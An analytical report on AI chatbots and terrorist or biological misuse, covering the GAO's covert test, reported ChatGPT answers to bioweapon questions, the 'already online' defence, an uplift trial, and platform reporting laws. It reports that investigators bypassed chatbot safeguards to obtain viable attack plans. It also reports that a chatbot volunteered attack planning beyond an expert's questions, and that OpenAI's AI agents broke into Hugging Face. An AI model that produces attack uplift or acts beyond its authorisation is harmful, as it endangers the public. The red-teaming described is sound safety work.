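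The next push in Washington came from a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. The GAO published the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* on 18 November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the report. In the spring, investigators had posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and the other two to a scenario about attacking the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). None of the scenarios involved a biological attack.

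All four chatbots refused some requests, but the investigators bypassed the safeguards and got usable information from each in under 12 hours. After consulting outside experts and visiting possible targets, the GAO judged the plans "largely viable". The plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date on which no event was scheduled, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

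CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the GAO conceded the details were "not novel" but argued that the chatbots had cut weeks or months of planning to hours. Anthropic objected that the investigators had not tried the same tasks without a chatbot, so they could not show uplift. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said it had not measured any gain in speed because that was outside its scope. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that readers could not always tell which details had come from ChatGPT. The test is good evidence that a determined user could get past the safeguards in the spring of 2026, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots made an attack more likely.

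The companies said they had since improved their products. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses, this time on the newer GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company checked these results. The companies' monitoring of users did not look strong either. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not establish whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

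The GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a government agency, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Hassan wants stronger safeguards before a model's release, regular updates, and reports to law enforcement about illegal activity. She will chair the Senate's Homeland Security committee from January 2027, when the Democrats take control, and has promised an early hearing on AI. Her committee will also "prioritize developing legislation", according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). She had already helped introduce a bill on chemical, biological and cyber risks from AI, according to her office. The test, which hurt nobody, has led to a more definite plan for developer rules in Congress than the explosions in Las Vegas and Palm Springs did, largely because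 Hassan was interested enough to ask for it and then gained the committee's chair.

### Why the response was muted

The small number of victims is the simplest explanation. The attacks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs killed only the men who carried them out, and the Montreal plot hurt nobody. Tumbler Ridge, with eight victims, led to the strongest response. But it was also the only case where the company had known about the attacker, and the apology, the new protocol and British Columbia's lawsuit were all about that. One case isn't enough to tell whether the response was due to the number of victims or to what the company knew. A foiled biological plot would have no victims either, but this might matter less, since Larry Wayne Harris's plague order in 1995 led to new rules although nobody fell ill.

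Guns and explosives also have their own laws and long-running political debates. After a bombing or shooting, prosecutors have charges to bring and legislators already have positions. Biological agents are also regulated, under the select agent rules, and a screening bill is pending in Congress, so this reason would apply to a biological plot too. It would probably be stronger if the plotter had bought DNA or stolen a listed agent, and would be weaker in Scenario A, where the plotter used ingredients that anyone may buy.

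It is also unclear whether the chatbots mattered. A shooter needs little technical advice, and people built bombs from published instructions long before 2022. Making a biological weapon is harder, so a model's explanations could more plausibly make a difference, but that difference would be no easier to prove. Livelsberger, Bartkus, Park and Van Rootselaar all died before any trial, but a plotter caught alive could face one, which would give the evidence a better chance of being heard. Prosecutors might read his conversations to a jury, or leave them out if they had enough other evidence.

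Of these reasons, voluntary reporting is the one most likely to depend on the facts of the attack. Miller used OpenAI's protocol to argue that a legal duty to report was unnecessary, and a company whose report had exposed a biological plot could make that argument much more strongly. AI companies say they watch especially closely for biological weapons, so a company that had flagged the plotter but not reported them would have a worse excuse than OpenAI had in Canada. OpenAI would find it hard to offer its new protocol, adopted after eight deaths, as the remedy a second time.

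## ChatGPT users who asked for biological weapons, and the "already online" defence

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer, and that some had received detailed answers. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the police, just as it had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter without reporting her. This is the closest thing so far to a biological near-miss involving AI, apart from the ricin case in India, where the chatbot's role is unclear. It does not qualify as one because nobody has shown that any of the users had begun to prepare an attack.

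### What the Journal reported

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarised the findings for the technology site Gizmodo. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of the big AI companies and researchers who study biological weapons. Specialists in biology and terrorism had reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Employees said a high school biology student could have followed some of them. "Hundreds" of users asked, but the published summaries do not give the number who got answers of that quality.

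OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons. It said it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and tests them before release, and a spokesperson called its safety measures "significantly stronger" than before, according to Herald Business. The company also said it reports conversations to the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. OpenAI had promised after Tumbler Ridge to apply this standard. Many of the biological conversations probably took place before that promise, so they are weak evidence of how the company applies it now.

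People familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the users were really trying to make weapons or testing what the chatbots would do, according to Mediafax's Romanian summary of the *WSJ*'s reporting, which adds that users had put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. One user who asked about a poison also wrote something about killing their parents. That could have been a threat or a bad joke, and OpenAI's staff probably could not have told which by rereading the conversation. The police can visit someone or check what they have bought, so there is reason to report doubtful cases to them as well as clear ones.

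The usual objection to a legal duty to report is that it would overwhelm the police with harmless conversations. A few hundred users in about a year, spread over many countries, would hardly do that. But those were only the users OpenAI had noticed, and a company that faced penalties for not reporting would report many more people to be safe, including some students and novelists.

OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse so often that they blocked health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The worry is legitimate, because a vaccine scientist and a would-be attacker may ask the same question. OpenAI now runs programmes that give approved researchers fewer automatic restrictions. If these work well, the company has less excuse for answering such questions from everyone else.

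### The official response

The Journal's report has not visibly led to any new rule. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) discussed it alongside two bills in Congress, but both bills came before the report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, including biological ones, within seven days. It is not obvious whether a user's question would count as an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, which appeared by 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. According to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), its sponsors were reacting to a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that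 hosts AI models.

The hack still drew most of the attention that autumn. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. Both cited the Hugging Face breach, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. State attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over harm to users, as PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reported in June. There is no public sign of an official inquiry into the biological conversations.

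In November Van Hollen called for action on "the very urgent matter of bioweapons and cyberattacks", according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*. He was responding to a new OpenAI model and Anthropic's sale of shares, and was also campaigning to replace Chuck Schumer as the Democrats' leader in the Senate. The Journal's report did not trigger the synthesis screening policy of 5 November either, which President Trump had ordered 18 months earlier.

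The hack probably took attention away from the biological report. The hack had a named victim and OpenAI had confirmed it, whereas the Journal relied mostly on unnamed sources and could not identify a plotter. Larry Wayne Harris's plague order in 1995 also hurt nobody, but the police had a suspect and three vials. Legislators may not act on a near-miss unless there is someone officials can charge. By banning accounts without calling the police, OpenAI made it less likely that anyone would find such a person.

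### The experts' transcripts

In April 2026, three months before the Journal's report, the New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave biosecurity experts alarming answers. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. One of the experts was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot went beyond his questions and began to plan an attack, with a "deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. The company added some safeguards, but he thought they were insufficient. He had signed a confidentiality agreement and could not name the company, so the public cannot tell which chatbot it was or check whether it improved.

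Kevin Esvelt of MIT shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A scientist in the Midwest, who asked to stay anonymous, received an 8,000-word answer from a Google product about making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said parts of the answer were wrong but it could still have significantly helped a malicious person.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked at one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought that the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together. He was more concerned about experienced people. Experts had written the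 questions in the transcripts, and a beginner might not have known what to ask.

All three companies said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's Gemini chats to be public and not harmful, and that its newest models would refuse the "more serious" requests, including the one about the pandemic virus. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act, and said Claude refuses some harmless biological questions out of caution. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

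These answers depend on different facts. An outside expert could check whether a newer model refuses a request, but whether a conversation made someone more able to cause harm depends on who that person is. The claim that the information was already public sounds like the simplest answer, and it would be the most likely first reply after a real attack.

### The argument that it was already online

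OpenAI had already used this defence after the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025, when it said that ChatGPT's answers had contained only information already on the internet. A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor arrested in Gujarat over the alleged ricin plot had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that, going by public reports, the doctor had looked for information already accessible online. The prosecuting agency's published statement on the charges is less specific than the investigator's account.

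The defence is easier to judge as a series of steps.

1. The facts in the model's answers were already public.
2. The attacker could have found them without the model.
3. Therefore the model added nothing to what he could do.

The facts are usually public. Alexe asked a popular chatbot about a virus and found that its answers broadly matched the published science. But a chatbot can also combine public facts into something that nobody has published. Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a new toxin, and Anthropic disputed whether anyone could use it but did not claim that it was already online. After covertly testing four chatbots, the GAO accepted that many of the details were on the internet but said the platforms could raise "ideas or methods" that basic research would not readily have turned up, according to CBS News.

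Whether the attacker could have found the facts depends on who he is. A doctor can read a scientific paper, while someone who left school at 16 may not know which paper to look for. Tax law is public too, but people still pay accountants to pick out the rules that matter to them, explain those rules, and spot mistakes in last year's return. A chatbot can offer similar help with biology. According to the Journal's report, the level of explanation struck employees, who thought a high school student could follow it.

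Pearl cites a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles for an attack, and notes that a decent manual would probably have told them the same. Ricin is a harder case, because extremists already share instructions for toxic agents, yet no recorded ricin plot has caused mass casualties. An AI company could conclude that knowledge was never the main obstacle. A critic could answer that the public instructions are bad, and that a chatbot that could identify their errors would add something not already online.

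Even if the attacker could have found everything himself, he might have given up first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the summary of its covert test, estimates that chatbots save weeks or months. If this untested estimate is roughly right, a plotter would have less time to lose interest, and his family or the police would have less time to notice him.

The defence also gets stronger as more chatbots give dangerous answers. Pearl suggests that uncensored versions of today's best models could be about two years away, as developers copy them into cheap open models whose safeguards users can strip out. Each company could then say that its model added little because a rival's chatbot would have given the same answers, even though the models together might have added a great deal. A fair measure of uplift would therefore compare a model with the internet as it was before chatbots.

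Even if the model added nothing, a government could still decide to regulate the developer. Harris might have found plague bacteria in a wild rodent instead of buying them, but officials regulated the suppliers of germs anyway. OpenAI's rules do not treat public availability as enough reason for a model to answer. After the GAO's test, the company pointed to its policy that models should refuse when the context suggests illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context", according to FedScoop. It also accepted that three of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators had fallen short of its policies.

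### What a laboratory trial found

The best evidence on whether a model adds anything comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they tried to complete five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless one. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to ask for.

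The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use the internet but not chatbots. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous questions. This tests the "already online" defence almost directly, because the internet group shows how far beginners get with information that is already online.

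| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and chatbots (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main outcome) | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Almost everyone failed at the main outcome, and the gap between the groups could easily have been due to chance. So few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. The chatbot group succeeded at growing cells more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants but met it among regular attenders.

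Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that access to an AI model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could lower the chance of success, leave it unchanged or more than double it. They put the probability that the true effect is positive at about 85 per cent. Using the same statistical model, they estimated that access makes completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed all three, that would mean about 9 successes per 100 people instead of 7, and possibly as few as 5 or as many as 16.

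The chatbot group also got further before failing. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were better at explaining routine procedures than at recommending specific materials, where they often made mistakes. Participants with chatbots first requested materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often.

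Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people who had one became less convinced that it did. Legislators and jurors would be in much the same position as the group without chatbots, because they too would have to imagine how much a chatbot helped.

Companies cannot rely on the trial for long, because it tested models from mid-2025 and OpenAI, for one, has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the chatbot group back, and users have had another year to learn how to get good answers. In July 2026 Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* quoted an expert who told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without intervention, the situation a year later was likely to be "much more risky". There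 appears to be no published trial of this kind with 2026 models.

The trial also tested only beginners, although several experts worry more about trained people. It covered only laboratory work, and Kuhn told the Times that experienced people often struggle more with turning a virus into a weapon than with making it. The trial did not include anything like the toxin plot in Scenario A, which would need less laboratory skill. However, the researchers had switched off the safety filters, so a member of the public using an ordinary commercial chatbot might get less help than the participants did.

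### Before a committee, a regulator and a jury

The defence would probably fail in a congressional hearing, because members would find a transcript easier to understand than a risk ratio. Senator Maggie Hassan said that a terrorist could come away from an AI platform with a "concrete playbook", even though the GAO had admitted that its chatbots' information was not new. But members who already oppose regulation could use the defence as a respectable reason to vote no.

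Committee members could also ask questions that the "already online" defence does not answer. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, members of the House asked AI companies what safeguards they have for users who request information on deadly weapons, and when they tell the police that a user plans to harm someone. A company cannot justify failing to report a user by pointing out that the answer was already on Wikipedia. After a biological plot, OpenAI would be most open to criticism over what it knew about the plotter.

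A regulator should take the defence more seriously, because a rule that prevents no harm still costs money and blocks useful research. The regulator would ask what a model adds across all its users. As a made-up example, if 100 people a year seriously attempted a biological attack and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there would be one successful attack every ten years on average. If models made success 1.4 times as likely, there would be one about every seven years. An effect too small to detect in a trial of 153 people could therefore matter to a regulator if each attack might kill thousands.

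The regulator could also require companies to measure uplift with current models. The GAO's test could not do this because, according to MeriTalk, the agency agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. A proper trial needs a laboratory, scores of volunteers and months of work, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. Requiring such a trial before every release would either cause long delays or produce results for models that companies had already replaced.

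In a criminal trial of the plotter, the defence would hardly come up. Prosecutors would use his questions to show what he intended, and it would not matter whether he could have found the answers in a library. A lawsuit against the developer is where it would be strongest, because victims would normally have to show that the harm would not have happened without the model. In cases about drugs and chemicals, some American courts have asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk, because only then is it more likely than not that the exposure caused a particular person's illness. On the simplest assumptions, the share of successes that would not have happened without a model is

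(RR − 1) / RR

where RR is the risk ratio. With the trial's estimate of 1.42, this is about 30 per cent, well short of the half that a jury would need. At the top of the interval, 2.62, it is 62 per cent. A trial of students growing a harmless virus could not decide such a case, but the company's lawyers would certainly cite it.

Jurors would also have evidence about the plotter himself, which might persuade them more than any average.

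| Evidence | Would weaken the defence | Would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Search history | Weeks of fruitless searching before the first chat | Manuals and papers downloaded before the first chat |
| Chat logs | He describes a failure and the model finds the cause | He asks for general facts that any search would return |
| Failed attempts | His failures stop once he follows the model's advice | The same failure recurs despite the advice |
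| Purchases | He buys what the model recommended, soon afterwards | He had his materials before he used a chatbot |
| Background | No scientific training | Years of laboratory work |

The dates of a plotter's chats would matter more than most of their content. In the Palm Springs case, for example, Daniel Park had allegedly begun buying chemicals before ChatGPT came out, which would help a company's defence. A mistake that appears in both the model's answer and the plotter's notebook would show that the plotter relied on the model, but the mistake is more likely to have hindered him than helped him.

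The company would hold much of this evidence, and some of it could disappear, as parts of the chat histories did in the GAO's test. A record-keeping rule like the one for DNA suppliers would help courts, but it would considerably reduce the privacy of everyone else who uses a chatbot.

If the police stopped the plot before the attacker had made anything, as in Scenario A, the company would say that the model had evidently not been much use. Prosecutors and campaigners could cite the trial in reply. Its chatbot users completed the work no more often than the others, but they got further before failing, so a plotter arrested halfway may have reached that point because of the model.

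## Duties on online platforms after terrorist attacks

Governments have sometimes regulated a technology company because an attacker used its product. The clearest case followed the attack of 15 March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of it live on Facebook. Facebook said that the broadcast lasted 17 minutes, that fewer than 200 people watched it live, and that nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Users then copied the video, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first day.

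New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons within four weeks but did not pass a law on violent online material until 2021. Australia, the gunman's home country, began with rules for platforms. Its government introduced a bill on 3 April 2019 in direct response to the livestream, and the bill became law two days later, according to Macpherson Kelley's *Australia introduces criminal sanctions for internet, content and hosting providers* (2019). Both houses passed it without amendment. Conventus Law (2019) reported that Arthur Moses, president of the Law Council of Australia, called it a "knee-jerk reaction to a tragic event".

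Australia had tightened its gun laws after a massacre in 1996, so its politicians had fewer gun reforms left to offer, and a federal election was due in May. This is probably partly why they targeted online platforms and acted quickly. Officials wrote the bill in under three weeks, which fits poorly with Kingdon's theory that crises favour proposals prepared in advance. But the eSafety Commissioner had already been regulating harmful online material since 2015, and the drafters took their definitions of online services from the law that created the commissioner's office.

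### What Australia required

Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019* applies to recordings that perpetrators or their accomplices make of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and violent kidnapping. Its exemptions include material that journalists publish in the public interest.

- **Telling the police.** An internet company that learns that people can use its service to see such material must refer it to the federal police within a reasonable time. This duty covers only violence that takes place in Australia. The maximum fine is 800 penalty units, which was A$168,000 for an individual in 2019.
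- **Removing the material.** Companies must remove it "expeditiously", a word that the Act does not define. An individual who fails to do so can go to prison for three years. National Law Review puts the maximum fine for a company at A$10.5 million or 10 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is greater.
- **Notices.** The eSafety Commissioner can notify a company that its service carries the material. If prosecutors later charge the company, the court presumes that it was reckless unless it can point to evidence that it was not.

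The Act would not have stopped the gunman. Its duty to tell the police would not have applied to his video, because he attacked people in New Zealand. The Act also does not cover the manifesto he posted, because it was a written document. The Act might have reduced his audience, and an audience was one of the things he wanted.

Australia has used the law sparingly. In the law's first five months, the regulator issued five notices, three of which worked, and nobody was prosecuted, according to The New Daily (2019). eSafety's *Submission* (2021) to a parliamentary inquiry reported 24 notices about 15 items by October 2021. Most of the items were versions of the Christchurch footage, and services removed 13 of the 15. None of the notices went to a major platform, because the big companies usually removed material after an informal approach.

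Several smaller services removed material only because they feared prosecution, and eSafety argued that the small number of notices was further evidence of deterrence. The small number could also mean that the law was unnecessary. At the same inquiry, Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, warned that heavy penalties could lead companies to suppress footage from activists and journalists, according to ZDNet's *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content*.

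The regulator gained the power to order removal in January 2022, under the Online Safety Act 2021. From then until December 2025 it issued 74 notices to services and hosts over illegal content of all kinds, and made 3,590 informal requests, according to eSafety (2026). Companies have become less willing to act on informal requests. After an attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi in December 2025, X fought to keep some of the footage up. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, told a royal commission that mainstream platforms now insist on a formal classification before removing content (Rintoul, *eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant told by X harrowing Bondi massacre content*). Classification typically takes 30 days, or five if the regulator pays for a faster review.

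Ministers seem to have lost interest in the 2019 Act. The inquiry recommended a regular forum with the industry, but in May 2026 the government only noted the recommendation, saying too much time had passed for a substantive response (Australian Government, 2026).

### The European Union's one-hour rule

The European Commission proposed its regulation on terrorist content online in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attacks. By then European cities had suffered several years of attacks, and cooperation with platforms had been voluntary. Christchurch strengthened the case for the regulation, but later attacks prompted the final agreement. In October 2020 an extremist murdered the French teacher Samuel Paty after an online campaign against him, and in November a gunman killed four people in Vienna. European interior ministers then demanded a deal by the end of the year, and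 negotiators reached one on 10 December. The regulation, numbered 2021/784, took effect in June 2022.

The EU regulation defines terrorist content to include instructions for making or using weapons or "noxious or hazardous substances" for a terrorist offence, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. A toxin recipe that an extremist posted on a forum would therefore count.

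1. An authority in any member state sends a removal order to a company that hosts the content.
2. The company must remove the content, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour. A company that has never received an order normally gets information about the procedure 12 hours beforehand.
3. The company keeps the removed content for six months, so that courts and investigators can use it.
4. The company and the person who posted the content can challenge the order in court.
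5. An authority can find that a company is "exposed" to terrorist content and make it take further measures.
6. Member states set the penalties. A company that persistently ignores orders can face a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

By the end of 2023, 23 of the 27 member states had named an authority to issue orders, and six countries had issued at least 349 between them, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). Germany issued 245 orders in 2025, about half as many as in 2024, and companies failed to carry out two of them (0.8 per cent). That year the German police sent far more informal tips to hosting companies, heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports. Ireland, where many American platforms have their European headquarters, issued its first order in 2025.

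The further measures can be modest. X's *TERREG Report 2025* gives terms of use that apply to every user as one example. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, warned during the negotiations that the regulation could restrict legitimate speech. In February 2026 the Commission announced that it would finish evaluating the regulation, and a revision may follow, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

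The EU also requires companies to report threats to life. Under the 2021 regulation, a host that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the police or prosecutors. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, also covers crimes that are not terrorism or imminent. A host must report any information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The Act does not require companies to search for threats. Fines for breaking it can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

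### Why American attacks led to hearings

Comparable attacks in the United States have produced no federal duties on platforms. In August 2019 a gunman posted a manifesto on the message board 8chan shortly before killing 23 people in El Paso, Texas. A House committee summoned the site's owner, and a Senate committee questioned executives from Facebook, Google and Twitter. In May 2022 another gunman, who had studied the Christchurch attack, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo and streamed the attack on Twitch. New York State then required social networks to let users report hateful conduct, but a federal judge blocked the law in February 2023 because it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

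Two laws explain much of this. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. It does not protect companies from federal criminal law, and Congress can change it, as it did in 2018 for sex trafficking. The First Amendment is a harder obstacle. It protects praise of terrorism unless the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, so a removal order like the EU's would often be unconstitutional. The parties also disagreed about how to change Section 230, since many Democrats wanted platforms to remove more content and many Republicans wanted them to remove less.

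Victims' families have sued platforms. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies' software had recommended Islamic State's posts in the same way as any others, and the justices found the platforms' connection to this attack too weak to count as knowing and substantial help. They also noted that the relatives had identified no legal duty requiring the companies to remove the group. The ruling leaves room for Congress to create such duties.

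In December 2015, six days after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr introduced a bill to require technology companies to tell the authorities about terrorist activity they discovered. They had put a similar clause in an intelligence bill earlier that year, but Senator Ron Wyden had blocked it. The new bill also failed.

However, American law already requires companies to report their users for one crime. A company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must tell a national clearinghouse, which passes the report to the police. The law does not require companies to search for the material. If it did, courts might treat the companies as government agents and throw out evidence they found without a warrant. A duty to report biological plots could copy this design.

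AI developers may also have weaker protection than platforms. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, but a chatbot writes its own answers. Wyden, who co-wrote the section, says it does not protect those answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Higher courts have not settled either point. The *Taamneh* ruling helps developers somewhat, since an attacker's victims would have to show that the company knowingly assisted him. But a chatbot that answers his questions about an attack is more directly involved in the crime than software that recommends videos to everyone, and a company whose staff had read the conversation would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

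### Which duties would fit a chatbot

Some platform duties would transfer easily to AI developers, while the best-known one, removal, would not.

| Platform duty | Applied to a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Official notice that dangerous material is available | Works. A regulator tells the developer that its model gives dangerous answers, and the company can no longer plead ignorance |
| Reporting threats to life | Works if staff or software notice the user |
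| Keeping records | Works, with a loss of privacy |
| Removal within an hour | Does not work, because the user has already read the answer |
| Measures to reduce risk | Works in part, through refusals and account bans |

Removal helped after Christchurch because each copy of the video could reach new viewers. A chatbot writes its answer on request, for one person, in private. Deleting the answer afterwards protects nobody and could destroy evidence, so the authorities would want the company to keep it. The developer would have to make the chatbot refuse the request, which calls for testing and safeguards rather than fast removal. A regulator's notice could still be useful after a test like the GAO's, in which investigators got usable attack plans from four chatbots. It could set a deadline for the company to fix the fault, with penalties for missing it.

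Australia has already used its online safety rules on AI companies. In March 2024 the regulator, eSafety, made Google and five other companies explain how they dealt with terrorist material. Google disclosed 258 user reports of suspected terrorist content made with its Gemini model, according to eSafety. In January 2026 eSafety began investigating whether xAI had broken an industry standard, after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make child sexual abuse material. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) records that Hugging Face, where developers release open models, changed its terms after talks with the regulator. People who upload powerful models there must now take steps to prevent child abuse and pro-terror material.

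The EU's rules are harder to apply to chatbots. The 2021 regulation covers content that a host makes available to the public at a user's request, so it excludes private conversations but might cover a chat that someone publishes through a link. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to companies that store information for their users, whether or not the information is published. A chatbot service that saves conversations arguably does this, at least for what the user types, but no EU court appears to have decided the question. In 2025 the Commission was considering whether to treat ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine, but that would not settle whether Article 18 applies, since the article covers only hosts. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents with models.

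If Article 18 does cover ChatGPT, OpenAI has a stricter duty in Europe than its voluntary promise to report "imminent and credible" risks. It would have to report a user it reasonably suspected was likely to commit a crime against someone's life, even if the attack was months away. The company would not have to look for such users, but it already does. Staff who had reviewed an account for violence, as they did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, would struggle to argue that they were unaware.

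### Laws that name dangerous AI users

No national government appears to have introduced a bill that specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous users to the police. British Columbia asked Canada's federal government for a legal threshold for such reports, but ministers left it out of Bill C-34. In the United States, state legislators have concentrated on children and suicide. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Common themes of these laws are telling users that they are talking to a machine, protecting minors, responding to crises and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills before state legislatures in 2026, so one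 of them may contain a duty to call the police.

When these laws require a company to notify someone, it is usually not the police. From 2027, California will require companies to report yearly on how often they refer users to crisis services, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). A second California bill, as introduced, would have required companies to notify a parent within 24 hours if a child with a linked account expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman says chatbot pushed her son to suicide* (2026). The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT before he killed himself, campaigned for the bill. California passed it in September with requirements for yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and OpenAI supported it, Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive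 feeds, AI chatbots* reports. A single death for which there was a chat transcript did much to bring about these rules on AI developers.

Germany has tried requiring social networks to report users to the police. In October 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle and streamed the attack on Twitch. Three weeks later the government announced a package of measures against right-wing extremism, which became law in 2021. From February 2022 large social networks had to send the federal police certain criminal posts, including death threats, along with details that could identify who wrote them. Google and Facebook's parent company sued, and in March 2022 a Cologne court ruled in their favour because EU law generally leaves it to the country where such companies have their European base to regulate them. The EU's Digital Services Act later replaced the German rules.

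The German police had expected about 250,000 reports a year, but a duty limited to biological weapons would probably produce far fewer. Such a duty would also be easier to defend in an American court than a general duty to report alarming conversations, because legislators could define the subject narrowly and copy the existing law on child abuse material.

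## Frontier AI laws and bills that name biological weapons

No American law requires an AI company to report a user who seems to be planning a biological attack. But California, New York and Illinois have passed rules for AI developers that name biological weapons. The European Union has its own rules, and there are several competing federal proposals in the United States. Whether a foiled plot would trigger any of these measures depends mostly on how they define harm.

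### Three state laws with one definition

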